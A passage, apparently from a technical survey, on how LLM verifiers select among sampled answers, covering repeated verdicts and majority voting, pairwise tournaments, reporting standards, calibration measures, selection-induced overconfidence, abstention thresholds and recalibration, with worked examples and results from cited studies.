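| written, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56% |
| weighted, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69% |
| weighted, 1 to 20 | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77% |

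If ties count as failures, the written mark is right 12% of the time and looks far worse than the others. If ties are broken at random, the gap between it and the weighted five-point mark is 13 points. Averaging the written mark over all 100 runs would also rank the correct attempt first, because that attempt never received the lower mark.

The rise from 74.7% to 77.5% is in pairwise accuracy. In the paper's best-of-5 test on the same benchmark, accuracy rose from 83.1% for a single attempt to 86.5% with the verifier. Coverage was 92.1%, so the verifier closed 38% of the gap between single-attempt accuracy and coverage. That result used eight evaluations on each of three criteria, or 24 per pair compared.

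### Why repeated verdicts share mistakes

Repeated verdicts on the same candidate tend to share errors, because a mistake missed once is likely to be missed again. This limits how much voting helps. If verdicts were independent and each was right 80% of the time, a majority of nine would be right 98% of the time. In simulations with artificial verdicts, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *VSTRESS*) found that a majority of five raised balanced accuracy by 11 points when the errors were independent, but not at all when the verdicts shared all their errors.

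Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own acceptance probability q. As the number of verdicts k grows, the majority vote accepts nearly every candidate with q above 50% and rejects nearly every candidate with q below 50%. Voting therefore reinforces the more likely verdict on each candidate, even when that verdict is wrong.

Let T_k and F_k be the true and false positive rates of a majority of k verdicts. Precision depends on them only through the ratio F_k/T_k, so voting lowers precision on a problem exactly when

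F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁,

that is, when it multiplies false acceptances by more than true ones. A rise in false acceptances alone isn't enough.

Iyengar illustrates the condition with a problem that has a solve rate of 40%. The verifier accepts 60% of the wrong answers with probability 0.75 each and the other 40% with probability 0.05 each, so F₁ = 0.47. With very many verdicts, a majority vote accepts all of the first group and none of the second, so F rises to 0.60, which is 1.28 times F₁. The example has two cases, which differ in how the verifier treats correct answers.

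- **Case A:** it always accepts 90% of them and never accepts the rest. T stays at 0.90, so precision falls.
- **Case B:** it accepts each one with probability 0.6. T rises from 0.60 to 1, or 1.67 times, so precision rises.

The same verdicts give very different results if the system ranks candidates by the share of verdicts that accept them. The table extends Iyengar's example to both rules and shows the accuracy each rule approaches as the number of candidates grows, with ties broken at random.

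| Verdicts per candidate | A, majority verdict | A, highest share | B, majority verdict | B, highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 46% | 46% |
| 3 | 54% | 70% | 46% | 36% |
| 9 | 51% | 93% | 46% | 13% |
| very many | 50% | 100% | 53% | 0% |

In case A, most correct answers have a higher q than any wrong one, so ranking by an accurate estimate of q puts them first. The majority verdict loses that difference because it treats a q of 75% and a q of 100% alike. In case B, the most persuasive wrong answers have a higher q than the correct ones, so a more accurate estimate makes the verifier select those wrong answers more reliably. In this example, accuracy with nine verdicts per candidate can therefore range from 13% to 93%, depending on the score rule and on how q varies between candidates.

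### What real judges did

Iyengar tested the condition on solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using verdicts from eight language models. Each call went to one of the eight at random. The table compares a majority vote over nine calls with a single call.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances multiplied by | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| True acceptances multiplied by | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Share of problems where precision moved as the condition predicts | 61% (down) | 86% (up) |
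| Change in success | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 points at N = 4, +4.8 at N = 64 |

MATH-500 meets the condition for voting to do harm, but GPQA doesn't. The harm on MATH-500 was negligible, and the main loss was eight useless calls per candidate. Someone who had tested voting only on GPQA would have expected a gain on MATH-500.

A third of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted as correct by at least six of the eight judges, which explains why more calls didn't help. Some of these answers may be mislabeled, so an evaluator should recheck a sample before attributing the errors to the judges.

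These calls went to different models, so they don't show what happens when one judge repeats its verdict, which could produce even more shared errors. Pooled error rates also predict the size of the effect poorly. On GPQA at N = 64, they predicted a gain of 10.0 points, twice the actual gain, because the judges' error rates varied with problem difficulty. A forecast that kept each problem's own candidates and acceptance rates predicted 4.6 points. The safest way to choose K is to measure selection at several values of K on the development problems.

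### Comparing candidates side by side

A verifier can also read two candidates together and name the better one, which Mahdavi and colleagues call GenSelect. In a knockout tournament, the loser of each comparison drops out. In an all-pairs tournament, every candidate is compared with every other, and the one with the most wins is submitted. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* uses a variant with fewer comparisons, in which each candidate is first compared with two others and then with only a few leading candidates, called pivots.

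| Method | Calls for N candidates | N = 8 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scoring, 32 verdicts each | 32N | 256 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Knockout | N − 1 | 7 | 63 | 255 |
| All pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 2,016 | 32,640 |
| Four pivots | N + 4(N − 4) + 6 | 30 | 310 | 1,270 |
| Knockout to 16, then 32 verdicts each | (N − 16) + 512 | – | 560 | 752 |

These counts assume one call per comparison, and each call includes two candidates. The knockout needs few calls, but a single wrong comparison can eliminate the only correct candidate. If that candidate wins each comparison with probability 0.9, it survives three rounds among eight candidates 73% of the time and eight rounds among 256 only 43% of the time. The real figures may be lower, because opponents in later rounds have already beaten other candidates.

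Dekoninck and colleagues favored an all-pairs tournament for selecting proofs, while Ma and colleagues favored grading each proof separately. Mahdavi and colleagues later compared the two methods with two models on both groups' test sets, using eight runs and 32 verdicts per proof, and found that neither was consistently better. One test set has 29 problems, so a single problem changes accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. With eight proofs per problem, the tournament needed about a ninth as many calls as separate grading, but this advantage disappears at around 65 proofs per problem.

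The combined method runs a knockout until a few candidates remain, then scores each of those repeatedly. On problems with final answers, it matched or beat the knockout alone and clearly beat majority voting over answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, it solved every AIME 2025 problem in all eight runs. There is much less evidence on proofs. On one olympiad problem, chosen because the model could only just solve it, the method selected a correct proof from 256 half the time, while the baseline never did.

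Tournaments, which compare candidates in pairs, need a different test from verifiers that score each candidate alone. A comparison doesn't label either candidate correct or incorrect, so there is no false positive rate to measure, and a tournament picks a winner even when every candidate is wrong. The model may also favor whichever candidate comes first in the prompt, so the test should show each pair in both orders or randomize the order. To estimate accuracy for every number of candidates N from one pool, the evaluator can store the result of every pair and simulate tournaments on random subsets. With 64 candidates for each of 300 problems, that takes 604,800 comparisons, or twice as many with both orders.

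### What a report must state

Two teams can test the same model on the same candidates and get different results if they turn its verdicts into scores differently. The right-hand column shows what a team might report.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | full text, with the model version and sampling settings |
| Verdicts per candidate | K = 8 |
| Score rule | share of verdicts that accept, with unusable outputs counted as rejections |
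| Tie rule | random choice among the tied candidates |
| Cost | 12,000 tokens per verdict, 96,000 per candidate |
| Variation between runs | best-of-32 accuracy 74.1%, standard deviation 0.8 points over ten runs on the same candidates |

Scoring the 19,200 candidates in one generator's selection test would take 1.8 billion tokens at 96,000 tokens per candidate. Twelve thousand tokens per verdict is realistic for a reasoning model. In Mahdavi and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-120B with the general prompt averaged about 17,000 on competition proofs and 31,000 on problems with final answers. They found that selection improved up to about 32 verdicts per proof, but not beyond that. If the evaluator stores every verdict separately, they can calculate the results for smaller K by drawing subsets, without new runs.

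Precision can vary a lot between runs when a verifier rarely accepts anything. With the strict prompt, GPT-OSS-120B had a precision of 94.6% on the final-answer problems, but the standard deviation over 32 runs was 12 points, because it accepted only 2% of the correct solutions. That standard deviation reflects only rerunning the verifier on the same solutions, so it doesn't replace error bars from resampling problems.

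## Testing whether stated confidence can be trusted

Many verifiers return a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. A verifier is calibrated if its scores match how often the candidates are correct, so that 80% of the candidates it scores at 0.8 are correct. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores within each problem, so it doesn't need a calibrated verifier. For example, squaring every score would change the stated confidence but not the submitted answers.

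Calibration matters when a system compares a score with a fixed threshold. The system may stop sampling once a candidate scores high enough, abstain if none does, or pass the problem to a person. Kim and colleagues generate solutions in parallel and stop all of them as soon as one intermediate answer scores above a threshold. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, score two candidates and draw more only if the verifier judges both wrong. On AIME 2025, with solutions from Qwen3-32B, their method reached 77% accuracy using three quarters as many tokens as majority voting.

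The confidence below which a system should abstain depends on the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a correct one. If the harm is four times the benefit, this threshold is 80%, as calculated earlier. A verifier that assigns 90% confidence to answers that are correct only 74% of the time therefore leads the system to answer when it should abstain.

### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram groups candidates by stated confidence and plots the share of correct candidates in each group. For a calibrated verifier, the points lie on the diagonal. The table gives example data for 100 made-up candidates.

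| Stated confidence | Candidates | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 6.8 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4.0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the score and the share of answers that are correct, weighted by the size of each group. Here it is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.08. When scores can take any value, the evaluator sorts them into bins, often ten, and compares the average score in each bin with the share correct.

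The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for a wrong one. In the 0.9 group, the 32 correct candidates contribute 0.1² each and the eight wrong ones contribute 0.9² each, for a total of 6.8. The total over all 100 candidates is 15.6, so the Brier score is 0.156. Lower values are better for both measures.

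A verifier can have a perfect ECE and still be useless for selecting answers. Of the 100 candidates, 48 are correct, so a program that scores every candidate 0.48 has an ECE of zero. All its scores tie, so best-of-N picks at random. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* and report AUC alongside ECE. The Brier score also penalizes the constant score, which gets 0.25 instead of 0.156. But Brier scores from different test sets are hard to compare, because a constant score equal to the average accuracy gets 0.25 when half of the candidates are correct and 0.09 when 90% are.

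ECE also tends to be too high on small samples, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy add to it in either direction. With 300 answers spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated verifier would have an ECE of about 0.06.

### Calibrated on all candidates, overconfident on submitted ones

Take the earlier example verifier again, which accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, and let half of the problems have a solve rate of 90% and half 10%. Suppose the verifier states 0.9 when it accepts a candidate and 0.1 when it rejects one. With 1,000 candidates for each kind of problem, the counts are:

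| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and correct | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Accepted and wrong | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Rejected and correct | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Rejected and wrong | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The verifier accepts 1,000 candidates, of which 90% are correct, and rejects 1,000, of which 10% are correct. Its accuracy is 90% and its ECE is zero.

Now the system draws many candidates for each problem and submits the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. As before, the submitted answer is right 98.8% of the time on easy problems and 50% on hard ones, or 74% overall, but the verifier's stated confidence is always 0.9.

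Easy problems supply 82% of the accepted candidates but only half of the submitted answers. The shift towards hard problems grows with N:

| N | Share of answers stated at 0.9 that come from hard problems | Share of answers stated at 0.9 that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 86% |
| 4 | 35% | 82% |
| 8 | 44% | 77% |
| 32 | 50% | 74% |

A verifier that was calibrated within each problem would not have this fault. It would state these probabilities instead:

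| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted candidate | 0.988 | 0.50 |
| Rejected candidate | 0.50 | 0.012 |

If the candidates for a problem are independent draws, the other candidates' scores give no further information about whether a given candidate is correct. So an accurate stated probability remains accurate after the verifier picks the highest-scoring candidate.

Both versions rank the answers to each problem in the same order, so best-of-N accuracy stays at 74%. They differ when the system may abstain. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, the system answers only when its confidence is above 80%. With the original scores, it answers every problem and averages 0.744 − 4 × 0.256 = −0.28 points per problem. With the scores calibrated within problems, it answers only the easy half and averages +0.47.

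To state these probabilities, a verifier needs information about how hard the problem is. A set of candidates often provides this, though a single candidate may not. In the example, the verifier accepts 82% of the candidates on easy problems and 18% on hard ones, so with 32 candidates, the number accepted almost always shows whether the problem is easy or hard.

Rare mistakes at the top of the score range can do even more damage. In the three-score example from the discussion of large N, 1% of candidates get the top score, and all of them are wrong. Suppose the verifier states 0.99 for these and the correct probability for the rest. Its ECE over all candidates is 0.01, but with 100 candidates per problem, 63% of the submitted answers come from that 1%, so the ECE on submitted answers is 0.63. An evaluation of stated confidence therefore has to use the submitted answers.

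### What happened with real models

Some models' scores are poorly calibrated even before selection. Garg and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rate pairs of solutions from 0 to 10. Without special training, the model gave nearly every solution a 10, although only about half were correct. If a 10 means certainty, the expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.5. Nearly all candidates also tie, so the ratings hardly help selection.

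They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that penalised confident mistakes heavily. The ratings spread over the scale, and the share of correct solutions rose with the rating, much closer to the diagonal than before. To avoid extreme penalties, the reward converts a rating v to the probability 0.1 + 0.08v, so a rating of 8 can't be read as 80%. It earns the most reward when the chance of being right is 74%, and a 10 is the best rating for any chance above 90%. The published diagram doesn't show calibration after selection.

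Models that state confidence in their own answers have a similar problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, and the models gave fewer than 5% of them a confidence below 0.5. Wrong answers often had high confidence too. Training Qwen3-8B with a reward based on the Brier score lowered its ECE but did not make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics benchmarks than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Selection exposes the same weakness in the two-group example, where confidence barely changes with difficulty.

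Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, measured how selection affects the accuracy of a verifier's stated confidence. Among answers to which their 9-billion-parameter verifier gave 80% to 90% confidence, 92% were correct when they counted all sampled answers, but 78% were correct when they counted only the highest-scoring of 32 candidates. The verifier was underconfident before selection and overconfident after it, so a correction fitted to all answers would have raised its stated confidence and made it more overconfident about the selected ones.

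Kim and colleagues compared verifiers that score each candidate alone with a multi-sequence verifier, which takes the generator's internal representations of all N answers as input. Its scores can therefore reflect how much the candidates agree, which is a clue to the problem's difficulty. The generator was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The table gives the Brier score on the submitted answers to MATH problems.

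| Verifier | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, one candidate at a time | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Same design as the multi-sequence verifier, one candidate at a time | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one candidate at a time | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Multi-sequence verifier | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

(These values appear to be twice the usual Brier score, so they are comparable only with each other.)

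As N grew from 4 to 64, the accuracy of the probe's selections rose from 72.0% to 74.3%, but its stated confidence became less reliable. Best-of-N accuracy alone does not show this decline. The confidence of the process reward model in the third row did not become less reliable, so the decline isn't inevitable for verifiers that score each candidate on its own.

The comparison between the second and last rows is the most informative because the two verifiers differ mainly in whether they see the other candidates. It suggests that seeing the whole set helps preserve calibration, though not completely. On AMC12, another set of competition problems, the multi-sequence verifier's Brier score still rose from 0.35 at N = 4 to 0.41 at N = 64. Its ECE on submitted answers at N = 64 ranged from 0.07 to 0.17 across the five benchmarks, which is too high for a system that has to distinguish 80% from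 90%.

### Abstention thresholds with a guarantee

A team can use labeled answers to find a score threshold above which few answers are wrong, without having to trust the stated probabilities. Statistical procedures can provide a guarantee for such a threshold. For example, they may ensure, with at least 90% probability, that at most 10% of answers above the threshold are wrong.

The calculation used earlier to bound the false positive rate also shows how many labels the guarantee needs. For one threshold fixed in advance, it needs 22 accepted answers with no errors. A team that tries 20 thresholds has to divide the permitted risk by 20, which raises the requirement to 51 accepted answers with no errors. If 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, the team needs about 195 of them. Rejected answers don't count towards these numbers, so the labeled set has to be larger.

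In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) tested such procedures on GSM8K solutions by seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 67 to 158 labeled problems per model to set the threshold. The target error rate was 25% lower than the model's own. On average, the standard procedure found a threshold in only 10% of trials and accepted 5% of the solutions. An improved version, which tests a fixed sequence of thresholds, found one in 28% of trials and accepted 16%.

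When a procedure rarely finds a threshold, its guarantee provides little assurance about the thresholds it finds. Trials without a threshold count as successes, so a procedure allowed to fail in 10% of trials can find thresholds in up to 10% of them and be wrong every time. In one of Balaji's simulations, the standard procedure found a threshold in 0.4% of trials, and 69% of those thresholds missed the target, mostly by a small margin. A report on an abstention threshold should therefore include how often the procedure finds one.

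Balaji then set thresholds using unselected solutions and applied those thresholds to best-of-n answers. The scores came either from the probabilities of the generated tokens or from a probe on the model's internal state. The table shows the error rate among accepted answers as a multiple of the target, so values above 1 are failures.

| Model and score | n = 1 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.87 | 1.52 |
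| Qwen3-4B, token probabilities | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, token probabilities | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The guarantee assumes that the labeled answers and the later ones come from the same process. Selection breaks that assumption, so the failures don't indicate an error in the mathematics. They are easy to overlook because most trials accepted nothing, so the error rate exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of all trials, within the 10% allowance. The values in the table come only from the 3% to 14% of trials that produced a threshold, so their exact size is uncertain.

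Changing the benchmark caused similar problems. Balaji applied the GSM8K thresholds to answers on other reasoning and general-knowledge tests, in 72 combinations of model, benchmark and score. The error rate exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the new task was harder than the target allowed for, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. In the median case, the threshold reduced the error rate among accepted answers only to 94% of the rate among all answers.

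### Recalibrating on the submitted answers

Recalibration replaces each score with the share of answers that proved correct at that score in a labeled sample. A common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, a and b:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b)).

With a positive a, the curve keeps the order of the scores, so it can't change which candidate best-of-N picks. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, used it on a score that measures how many of a model's checkable claims agree with databases and physical laws. Fitting the curve on half of the data reduced the ECE from 0.093 to 0.060. That was a correction for individual claims. A system that selects has to fit the curve to selected answers:

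1. Take a random sample of problems from the real workload.
2. Run the complete system on each one, with the final N and the final rules for selection and stopping.
3. Label the submitted answer, and record its score.
4. Fit the curve on some of the problems and measure calibration on the others.

In the two-group example with large N, this changes the stated confidence from 0.9 to 0.74, which matches the average accuracy, but the system still gives the easy and hard halves the same confidence. Adding the share of accepted candidates as a second input would bring the stated confidence close to 0.988 for the easy half and 0.50 for the hard half. Zhuang and colleagues take this approach, using both an answer's score and information about how the system selected it. They report gaps between confidence and accuracy of at most 2.7 points in 184 settings, though they developed both the method and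 the models.

Recalibration needs many problems because each one provides only one submitted answer. Estimating an 80% success rate to within five percentage points takes about 250 submitted answers with similar scores. In the specification given earlier, the answers should come from the workload sample, because the selection test deliberately has a different mix of solve rates. If 150 of the sample's 300 problems are used for fitting, that is enough to fit a curve with two or three parameters, but not a separate correction in each of ten bins. Checking the result on the other 150 gives a margin of error of about seven points on overall accuracy.

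Labeling takes less work than in a selection test because only the submitted answers need labels. At two and a half hours per proof, labeling 300 submitted proofs would take 750 hours.

Recalibration can also show that a verifier is not good enough for the target. When Balaji set the thresholds on best-of-32 answers, the guarantee held again, but in three of the four cases in the table above, the system accepted at most 0.5% of the answers. In the fourth, the Qwen3.5-4B probe, it accepted 22%, up from 9%, because selection had made the answers more accurate.

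The correction is valid only under the conditions the team fitted it for. In the two-group example, the recalibrated verifier assigns an accepted answer a confidence of 0.74 at large N. The table shows how often such an answer is correct after one change to those conditions.

| Change | Share of these answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| none | 74% |
| N reduced to 4 | 82% |
| hard problems make up 80% of the workload instead of 50% | 60% |
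| better generator, with a solve rate of 30% on hard problems | 89% |

The last row was calculated with the verifier's error rates unchanged, but a better generator's mistakes are often harder to catch, so the true figure could be lower. The team should therefore refit the curve whenever it changes N, the generator, the verifier's prompt or the stopping rule. The problem mix can also change on its own, so the team has to keep labeling a random sample of submitted answers. With 100 labels, the margin of error is about nine points, which is small enough to detect the drop from 74% to 60% but probably not the smaller shift caused by reducing N.
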